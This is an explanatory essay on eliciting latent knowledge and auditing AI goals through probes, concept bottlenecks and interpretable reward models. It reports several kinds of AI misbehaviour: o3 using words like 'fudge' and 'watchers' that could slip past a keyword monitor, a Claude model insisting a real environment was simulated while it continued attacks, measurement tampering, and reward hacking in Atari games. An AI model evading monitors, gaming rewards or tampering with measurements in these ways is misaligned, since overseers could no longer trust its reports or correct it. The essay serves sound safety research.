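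This is a real reason for hope. Someone solving a cipher can recognise the right key because it makes the whole message readable, while a wrong key produces nonsense almost everywhere. But the comparison holds only if there is a single right key, and several translations of a messy ontology might each make good sense of most of the network. ARC also wanted a procedure for recognising the right answer in any model, not just an assurance that people would know it when they saw it.

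Mathematical logic gives a reason to worry that a translation can produce the right answers while matching human terms to the wrong representations. An interpretation of a language assigns an object or property to each of its terms. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, a standard formal language, has an interpretation that makes them all true. Suppose the sentences are the annotators' answers and the network supplies the objects. A reporter trained only to make those answers true might connect "diamond" with the network's representation of eggs, if that happened to give the right answers. The reporter would then be using the wrong dictionary to translate faithfully, rather than simulating anyone.

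Adding labels makes accidental matches less likely. Suppose a network contains 1,000 yes-or-no variables that have nothing to do with diamonds and behave like coin tosses. Each has a 1 in 32 chance of matching five labels, so about 31 of them would match all five. With 20 labels, the expected number of matches falls to about 0.001. But a reporter may also combine variables, and there are vastly more combinations than variables, so a large enough reporter can find accidental matches for a long list of labels. More labels also cannot rule out a variable that tracks what annotators will believe, because it matches every label they give.

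A better constraint is that the dictionary must match how the network works. The part called "diamond" should connect with the parts called "vault" and "theft" in sensible ways, and changing it should have the effects that removing a diamond would have. One proposal is to train the reporter on interpretability experts' judgments about particular parts of the network, rather than on what they see in the video. Another is to follow each concept from when it first appears in training, while the network is still simple. Both proposals need better interpretability tools than researchers have, and a reporter trained on experts' judgments would also learn their mistakes.

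#### How far could an automatic method extend a concept?

Alignment researchers have also debated whether an algorithm could extend human concepts safely without further help. Suppose it takes labels for the easy cases and produces a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and that correctly answers "yes" in at least one case people could not have judged. One could then add that case to the training data and run the algorithm again. If the algorithm succeeded every time, repeating this process long enough would cover every case.

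That conclusion seems too strong, because some cases depend on what people want. Suppose a machine replaces the diamond with its exact mirror image, and a surgical robot does the same to a pet dog. The diamond's owner would probably not mind. The dog would appear healthy but then starve, because its body could no longer digest ordinary food. A method would apparently need information about why people care about diamonds and dogs to identify when "still in the vault" and "healthy" are no longer safe descriptions, yet its training data contained only factual answers about easy cases.

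Critics of this argument reply that repetition cannot create information. If the original labels already determined the harder answers, the repeated steps were only a slow way of calculating them. If they didn't, each step adds a guess and treats it as a fact, so errors accumulate. If each of 100 steps had an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be only about 37%. The argument also assumes that one can always find a network whose calculations contain what the next step needs. Nobody has turned the argument into a proof that automatic ontology identification is impossible.

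A reporter could also answer "unclear". It would not have to decide whether diamond dust is a diamond, as long as it recognised an ordinary theft that people had missed. A planner could then choose only plans for which the answer is clearly "yes". ARC likewise limits itself to plain factual questions, which it argues may be enough to use a system safely. But as with the mirror-image dog, a case may look clear to people because they do not know what to worry about.

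### Experiments with known answers

Researchers cannot test these methods directly on facts that nobody knows, so they test them on models built to have information and not report it. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained language models on 12 datasets to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They then trained probes on the models' activations for "Alice" prompts and tested whether the probes could recover the correct answers for "Bob" prompts.

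They usually could, especially in the middle layers. The best method recovered 89% of the difference between truthful and untruthful contexts on a ranking measure where guessing scores 0.5. For example, if a model's answers scored 0.90 with Alice and 0.20 with Bob, the probe would score about 0.82 in Bob's cases. When the test questions were harder than the ones used to train the probe, it recovered 75%. A separate detector that looked for unusual activations scored 0.95 at distinguishing untruthful behaviour.

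These results are encouraging for catching a model whose output contradicts what it represents. They are less informative about ontology identification, because people understand the facts involved and the researchers had correct labels for them. The models had also learned the correct answers alongside Bob's errors, so they probably contained a representation of the truth in human terms.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) is closer to the diamond vault example. Its four text datasets, one of them modelled on that example, give a model several measurements of whether some event happened. The measurements are reliable in a trusted set of cases but may have been tampered with elsewhere. When every measurement is positive, a detector has to tell whether that is because the event occurred or because of tampering. The paper's methods did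 better than simple alternatives on most of the datasets but were well short of perfect.

Other researchers have tried to find what a model represents as true without using human labels, which would remove the annotators that a reporter might imitate. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned each question into a pair of statements, one answering "yes" and one answering "no". They looked for a probe *p* that gives the two statements opposite and confident scores, by minimising

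[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min[*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)]²,

where *x*⁺ and *x*⁻ are the activations for "yes" and "no". The first term is zero when the two scores add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. Across six models and ten datasets, the probe was on average four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

*Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe can make both terms zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, not just truth. For example, let *h* be 1 if the question mentions a fruit and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h* makes both terms exactly zero, although it has nothing to do with the answer. In the paper's experiments, adding irrelevant words to the prompts could make the method find those words instead of the truth. When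 a prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, the method could find her opinion instead.

Removing the labels does not rule out a human simulator, because "what an annotator would believe" also satisfies the formula. Training with labels does not solve the problem either. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained with labels on simple statements could fail when the statements were negated. A probe that had found a representation of truth should still work after such a basic change.

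A more recent paper from the MATS research fellowship compared ways of extracting secrets from models that had learned to conceal them. The most effective technique in every setting used only the model's text. The auditor wrote the beginning of the model's answer and let the model continue, which often revealed the secret. Methods that examined the activations also helped consistently, but less. Completing an answer is useful for auditing secrets that fit into a sentence, but it will not reveal a concept without a human name unless the model can put that concept into human terms.

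### The state of the problem in 2026

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either have made significant progress towards solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge or have a clear idea of why it was hard. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center held a public competition for ideas on solving it. The competition received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but none of the proposals fully solved the problem. In 2026, Anthropic researchers still listed eliciting latent knowledge among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise, unlike those where public benchmarks can measure success.

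The Alignment Research Center has since moved away from trying to train an honest reporter directly. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* still aims to separate cases where the diamond stays in the vault from cases where it only appears to. It proposes finding out why the predictor expects to see a diamond in ordinary cases, then flagging any new case where the same prediction arises in a different way. Auditors would not need to know which variable means "diamond", but they would still need to decide whether a flagged case was a theft or something new but harmless.

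This approach depends on explaining how networks produce their outputs, which has become the main subject of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC is currently working on a much simpler question than the vault, which is how often a network does a particular thing. One can estimate this by running the network on many random inputs and counting. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, describes ARC's "matching sampling principle", the conjecture that a method which analyses the network's structure can always estimate such a quantity at least as well as sampling does. ARC is studying small networks with random weights and has opened a public contest to improve its estimates for them. These networks have learned no concepts, so success would be an early step towards explaining a trained network.

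Researchers disagree about the prospects of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) agenda. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for more than a year, explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) why he became sceptical. But ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) reports that the new principle has led to many concrete problems to work on and faster progress over the preceding 15 months.

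Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026 and gave his estimates in *Returning to ARC*. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation in principle, but less than 50% likely that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months. An auditor who needs to check a concept label today therefore cannot count on a general method and has to look for independent ways of learning the truth.

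### Familiar words with unfamiliar meanings

In the worst case in ARC's report, a word stays the same but its meaning changes. A milder, related problem occurs in models that reason in writing before they answer. Developers reward these models mainly for reaching good answers, so the wording of the intermediate steps can drift. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models mixed languages in its reasoning. The company found that rewarding the model for keeping to one language made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance.

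Changes of meaning are harder to spot than changes of language. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) examined the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and related models during tests for covert misbehaviour, and found ordinary English words used in unusual ways. "Watchers" usually seemed to refer to people or systems that might be overseeing the model, "fudge" to sabotage, and "vantage" to gaining an advantage. Other passages repeated words such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadow" in ways that were difficult to interpret.

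A monitor that searched o3's reasoning for "sabotage" would miss a plan to "fudge" a result. People could add "fudge" to the list, but they would first have to notice it, and the word also has an ordinary meaning, to be vague. This resembles the case of the small model that gave "lack" as a synonym for brevity, except that nobody tried to teach o3 a new word.

Reading more examples helps readers guess what a word means, but a guess can make every sentence sensible and still be wrong. Replacing the word is a stronger test. Researchers could take passages in which a model has written "watchers", substitute "evaluators", and let the model continue from there. If it reaches the same decisions about as often as before, the two words are probably interchangeable in those passages. If its decisions change, "evaluators" may miss part of what "watchers" meant to the model, or the new wording may have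 affected the model simply because it was unfamiliar. To check for an effect of unfamiliar wording, the researchers could make similar substitutions with words whose meanings are not in doubt.

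## Deciding what the readings show about a system's goals

For an auditor's purposes, a system's goal is whatever property of outcomes keeps determining its choices as circumstances change. For example, a medical system that aims for healthy patients will drop a treatment that stops working, while one that aims for healthy-looking records will keep it as long as the records look good. The auditor therefore needs readings from many cases, including some in which the two goals favour different treatments.

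### Which parts have to be readable

An auditor may not need to read the whole system. Suppose it predicts the outcome *o*(*a*) of every available action *a*, gives each outcome a score *V*, and takes the action with the highest score:

*a** = argmax over *a* of *V*(*o*(*a*)).

The system's goal lies in *V*. To verify it, the auditor has to know what the inputs to *V* mean, how *V* weighs them, and whether anything else can affect the choice. The auditor doesn't need to understand the search that proposes actions, or most of the calculation behind the predictions, as long as the predictions reaching *V* are accurate.

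AlphaZero is roughly a system of this kind. Its developers supplied the rules that define a win, and its evaluation of a position estimates the result of the game. So the grandmasters could be confident that a strange queen sacrifice was aimed at winning, even if they couldn't explain why it worked.

Many networks have no separate *V*. A network that maps a patient's file directly to a treatment may mix prediction and evaluation in the same layers, so the auditor has to intervene on its parts to find out what each one does.

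### Unnamed means and unnamed ends

Suppose the medical system computes a score labelled "patient's health" for each treatment, and the unnamed pattern R-17 often changes the system's recommendation. What this implies about the system's goal depends on R-17's role.

If R-17 responds to an early sign of disease that doctors have overlooked, it is an unnamed means to a named end. The reading shows a high health score for surgery and no explanation of why the score is high. An auditor can test this interpretation by fixing the health scores of all the treatments and then changing R-17. If R-17 matters only because of what it implies about health, the recommendation *Y* should stay the same:

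P(*Y* | do(*H* = *h*, *Z* = *z* + *δ*)) = P(*Y* | do(*H* = *h*, *Z* = *z*)),

where *H* stands for the health scores and *Z* for R-17.

If the recommendation still changes, the system may have an unnamed end. The reading would then show health scores that are level or that favour a treatment the system doesn't recommend. In a bottleneck without a side channel, the unnamed end could act only through leakage, so some named score would look slightly wrong whenever that end affected the recommendation. Pierucci and colleagues imagine an internal variable that combines oversight, the available tools, uncertainty and progress on the task into one distinction with no counterpart in human psychology. They note that such a variable could steer actions without being a goal. R-17 might likewise carry ordinary health information by a route that bypasses the health score, so failing the test is a reason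 for suspicion but doesn't prove that the system has an alien end.

The label may also have shifted, so that "patient's health" now tracks what the records will show. In this case the reading looks ideal. The system recommends the treatment with the highest health score, nothing unnamed affects the choice, and R-17 passes the test above because it changes the recommendation only through the mislabelled score. To discover the problem, the auditor needs independent checks on patients whose records don't match their condition.

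A shifted label is therefore the most dangerous of the three for someone who relies on readings, although it involves no unfamiliar concept. An unnamed means may be harmless despite looking the strangest.

### Rejecting a plan without understanding it

Christiano and colleagues argue that people may be able to use a system safely without understanding any of its reasoning. Suppose the SmartVault, an AI-run building that guards a diamond, proposes a plan that nobody understands. If a truthful reporter answers "no" to "Is the diamond still there?", the owner can reject the plan without knowing how the theft would work or what the system was aiming at.

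Narrow elicitation covers only questions that people already understand and whose answers would be clear to anyone who knew what was happening. The reporter does not have to teach people new concepts, and it may attribute events they cannot understand to chance.

The same approach could protect people as well as diamonds. Normally, a person looks well on video for the simple reason that they are well. The alternatives include an actor, a moving picture in front of the camera, and tiny machines that control the person's neurons. In each, somebody has done extra work to make the scene look normal. A truthful reporter would only have to say that the simple explanation is false.

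One of the report's examples shows the limit of what narrow elicitation may leave out. Alice asks Bob for a random number and he answers "7". If tiny machines in his brain influenced the choice, narrow elicitation need not reveal it, because people had no explanation for the 7 beyond chance. But if she asks for the capital of France and the machines produce the answer "Paris", it would be plainly false to say Bob answered from what he learned at school.

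Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow answers are enough. They argue that the reporter doesn't need to settle borderline cases, because if it ever becomes unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. People who stay safe can decide later what they want from the distant future, for example by handing decisions to slightly wiser versions of themselves, one day at a time. Meanwhile, the AI system would only have to protect them and preserve their options.

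#### What the argument requires

The answers have to be truthful, which again requires telling a direct translator from a human simulator, an unsolved problem. They also have to be truthful almost always, because the system searches through many plans. Suppose it considers 10,000 plans, 100 of which hide a theft, and the reporter misses 1% of those. On average, one plan that hides a theft will pass. If that plan also produces the most attractive video, the search will select it.

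A system's own account of its situation is a poor substitute for such a reporter. Pierucci and colleagues discuss cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic told Claude models that they were in a simulation, although a configuration error had given them access to real systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, despite substantial evidence that it was not. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not reliably stop the attacks. Anthropic later warned against inferring what the model believed from those statements alone.

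People also have to ask the right questions. Asking "Is the diamond still there?" would not reveal that the plan locks a cleaner inside the vault. Adding questions helps only with harms someone has thought of.

Some harms are hard to recognise even for a person looking straight at them. Christiano and colleagues describe a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer has chosen so that, five years later, the viewer decides to devote their life to making paperclips. The viewer never notices anything wrong, and narrow elicitation would not flag the advertisement. They suggest comparing the viewer with possible versions of the same person who saw other advertisements. Nearly all of those versions would think the paperclip plan was bad, which is a reason to distrust the viewer's decision.

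This remedy assumes that healthy development is the usual outcome. Christiano and colleagues give the counterexample of an atmosphere that slowly drives people mad unless its composition is almost exactly right. If the system compared many possible atmospheres, most of the people it imagined would go mad, and sanity would look like the exception. The researchers regard the method as a best guess that needs much more work.

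#### Harms that nobody has conceived

Pierucci and colleagues raise a more general objection, that safety testing covers only dangers people can already describe. They call this the problem of construct completeness.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) monitors three concepts in a model's activations during training: taking illegitimate shortcuts, deceiving an evaluator, and being aware of an evaluation. For each concept, the researchers wrote 80 pairs of similar sentences that differed in that concept, then averaged the differences between their activations to get a direction. Each direction correctly sorted all 20 new pairs in a test, but a method that was right only 86% of the time would still sort all 20 correctly in about one test in 20. The test also shows only that the directions separate sentences people wrote to express these concepts. A monitor built this way has no direction for concepts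 its designers never considered.

The objection applies more strongly to monitors of this kind than to narrow elicitation. Narrow elicitation asks about outcomes, such as whether the diamond is missing, so it can reveal a theft whatever internal concept produced it. A plan can avoid detection only by causing a harm that people haven't thought to ask about or wouldn't recognise.

Narrow elicitation also doesn't verify the system's goal, because a "yes" is compatible with many goals. For example, a medical system whose only goal concerns records will propose treatments that really work if people reject all the others. People still have good reason to reject a particular plan when the answer is "no."

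### The Pong agent that watched the wrong paddle

Named concepts have helped researchers find a mistaken aim in at least one well-documented case, in the video game Pong. A player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball past an opponent. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents to play Pong and eight other Atari games through a series of bottlenecks. Each agent received a list of objects with properties such as position and size, and fixed formulas calculated relations between the objects, such as distance and speed. A small neural network learned to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers converted it into a decision tree that people can read. The agents scored about as well as ordinary networks that the team trained on the same games.

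In Pong, the tree chose a move by comparing the vertical positions of the two paddles, and largely ignored the ball. The researchers noticed that the opponent is programmed to follow the ball with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may have been the more reliable guide.

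To check the reading, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but left it playing. The agent's score fell to the level of random play. The same thing happened to ordinary networks, whose fault had been harder to see because maps of the parts of the screen that mattered to them highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked like a sensible basis for playing. When the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent, it played well with or without a visible opponent.

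The conditions were unusually good for an auditor. The concepts came almost without error from the game's memory, so their meanings were clear, and the list already included the concept that caused the problem. A follow-up, *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024), replaced the memory readings with an object detector that learned without labels, which is closer to what a real application would need.

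Whether the agent had the wrong goal is also debatable. Delfosse and colleagues call the fault goal misalignment, but the agent was rewarded for winning points, and relying on the paddle could equally be a poor way to win them. The tree shows which measurement determines each move, but it has no separate part that evaluates outcomes, so we cannot use it to decide between the two descriptions.

The game Kangaroo gives a clearer example of a wrong aim. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her child, but punching monkeys on the ground floor earns more points. The agents learned to stay there and punch. The fault lay in the reward, which encouraged this behaviour. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving towards the child, and the agents then completed the level.

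Readable rewards can still be wrong. In a skiing game where the player has to pass between pairs of flags, the researchers first added a reward based only on the skier's distance from the flags. The agent learned to stop between two flags. Nobody had foreseen that this would maximise the reward, and the researchers had to add another one for speed.

### Reward models built on named concepts

Developers of language models often train them with a reward model, a separate network that scores replies by how much people would probably like them. A readable reward model can show what training encourages. This is indirect evidence about the trained system's goals, because a system may learn something else even from a good reward, as happened in Pong.

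Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, built a reward model from ten named concepts, including helpfulness, honesty, safety and verbosity. The reward for a reply *y* to a prompt *x* is

*r*(*x*, *y*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ(*x*) *c*ₖ(*x*, *y*),

where *c*ₖ is the reply's score on concept *k*, and the weight *w*ₖ depends on the prompt. The probability that people prefer *y* to *y*′ is *σ*(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y*′)), where *σ* converts any number into a value between 0 and 1.

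Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 1 and verbosity a weight of 0.5. A short reply scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for verbosity, for a weighted total of 2.5. A long reply scores 1.8 and 2, for a total of 2.8. The model predicts that people will prefer the long reply 57% of the time, and its weights show that length is the reason. A developer who doesn't want to train a long-winded system could lower the verbosity weight.

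In their experiments, Laguna and colleagues tried to reduce the labelling needed by choosing concept labels according to the model's estimate of how much it would learn from each. The model learned to predict the concepts faster than one given randomly chosen labels, and it predicted people's overall preferences about as accurately. The study doesn't report anyone finding a wrong aim by reading the weights. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, supplied the concept labels, so "honesty" means whatever GPT-4o labels as honest. An auditor would also have to examine the weights over many prompts, because a network computes new ones for each prompt and could give safety a low weight on an unusual request.

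Other researchers look for named concepts in existing reward models. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) tests six, including agreement, hedging and verbosity. It measures how closely each concept's direction in the activations aligns with the direction that raises the reward, with 1 being a perfect match. It then adds the concept's direction to the activations in varying amounts and records the change in reward. In a reward model called Skywork, agreement had the highest alignment, at 0.340, and adding one unit of its direction raised the reward by about 1. This could be a useful warning, because a model rewarded for agreeing may learn to flatter its users.

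In a second reward model, ArmoRM, no concept had an alignment above 0.080. Squaring the alignment gives the share of *w*'s squared length that lies along a concept's direction. That share is about 12% for agreement in Skywork and at most 0.6% for any of the six concepts in ArmoRM. According to Laguna and colleagues, ArmoRM combines scores for several named objectives, much as a concept bottleneck does. A reward model built from readable parts can therefore look opaque to an auditor who tests for different concepts.

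Sparse autoencoders break activations into many simpler features, so researchers do not have to fix the list of concepts in advance. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) had GPT-4o describe each feature from the texts that activate it. GPT-4o described one feature associated with preferred replies in terms of privacy, respect and responsible communication. That feature might reflect a reward for behaving ethically or for mentioning ethics, and the two rewards would train very different systems.

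*IR³* (2026) applies the same kind of breakdown to a reward function that it reconstructs using inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that work backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. The result is a scorecard of the features behind each score. This approach comes closer to the trained system's own goal, but different rewards can explain the same behaviour, as they do for the two medical systems whenever the records are accurate.

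### Why a small side channel is no assurance

Removing one concept fixed the Pong agent because only the listed objects could affect its decision. A language model with unnamed parts is harder to correct. In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), Guide Labs suppressed concepts in Steerling-8B that were active during harmful replies, and also overwrote the model's concepts with the pattern for a refusal. The share of test prompts that produced harmful replies fell from 80% to 29%. The company doesn't establish why some harmful replies remained, and unnamed parts of the model are only one possible cause. The figures are also the company's own, and they combine the two methods, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from suppressing the concepts that an auditor had identified.

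An auditor might still hope that a model is safe if its unnamed parts contribute very little. Simple arithmetic shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose a system adds up the contributions to each of two actions:

| | Safe action | Other action |
|---|---|---|
| Named concepts | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Side channel | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.1 |

The system takes the other action. The side channel supplies 0.2 of the 4.1 total in the comparison, or about 5%, and it decides the result. An auditor who read only the named concepts would have predicted the safe action.

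The side channel's average share can be far smaller. If it contributes nothing to 99 similar choices and 0.2 to the hundredth, its average share is about 0.05%. The same caution applies to the 12.4% of Steerling-8B's word scores that comes from outside its concepts. Benign leakage, as Espinosa Zarlenga calls it, can tip a close choice in the same way, even when the model responds well to corrections.

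Rare effects also add up over a long task. If the side channel determines one choice in 100, and the choices are independent, there is about a 40% chance that it determines at least one of 50 choices. One may be enough to matter, for instance if the choice is whether to copy a confidential file.

A limit on the largest possible contribution would be much better evidence than a low average. Suppose the design prevents the side channel from adding or subtracting more than *b* for any action. It can then change the difference between two actions by at most 2*b*, so the named concepts determine the choice whenever

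named score of the best action − named score of the next best > 2*b*.

With *b* = 0.2, the side channel cannot reverse a lead above 0.4. The safe action in the example led by only 0.1. A system could refer any choice with a lead below 0.4 to a person. This guarantee covers only the side channel, because leakage inside a named score would count towards the lead.

If a superhuman system outperforms people because it judges close cases better, such a rule could lead to worse decisions by sending many of those cases back to people.

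### The conclusions that each finding permits

One confirmed case of a system acting on the wrong consideration is enough to show a fault, even if the list of concepts is incomplete. The Pong agent's collapse when it had no visible opponent is an example. To conclude that a goal is sound, an auditor also needs evidence that nothing else determines the system's choices. In the table, a label is "tested" if the auditor has compared it with facts obtained independently of the system, including in cases where rival goals would lead to different choices. The remainder is anything beyond the labelled meanings that affects choices, whether through a side channel or through leakage.

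| Concepts | Labels | Remainder | Permitted conclusion about goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Tested | None found | The named considerations explain the system's choices in cases like those tested. A goal that differs only in other cases is still possible. |
| Complete | Tested | Unnamed | The system uses something the task doesn't require. Its goal is unverified, and a version without the remainder may do as well. |
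| Complete | Untested | None found | The choices follow the scores, but the scores may track what annotators would believe. |
| Incomplete | Tested | Named, with its labels also tested | The first conclusion applies once the auditor has added the new concepts and found no further remainder. |
| Incomplete | Tested | Unnamed, with no effect once the tested ends are fixed | The remainder is probably an unnamed means to a named end. |
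| Incomplete | Tested | Unnamed, with an effect even when the tested ends are fixed | The system may have an unnamed end. People can still reject a plan if a reliable answer shows that it causes a harm they recognise. |
| Incomplete | Untested | Named or unnamed | The readings may suggest faults to investigate, but they give no assurance that the goal is sound. |
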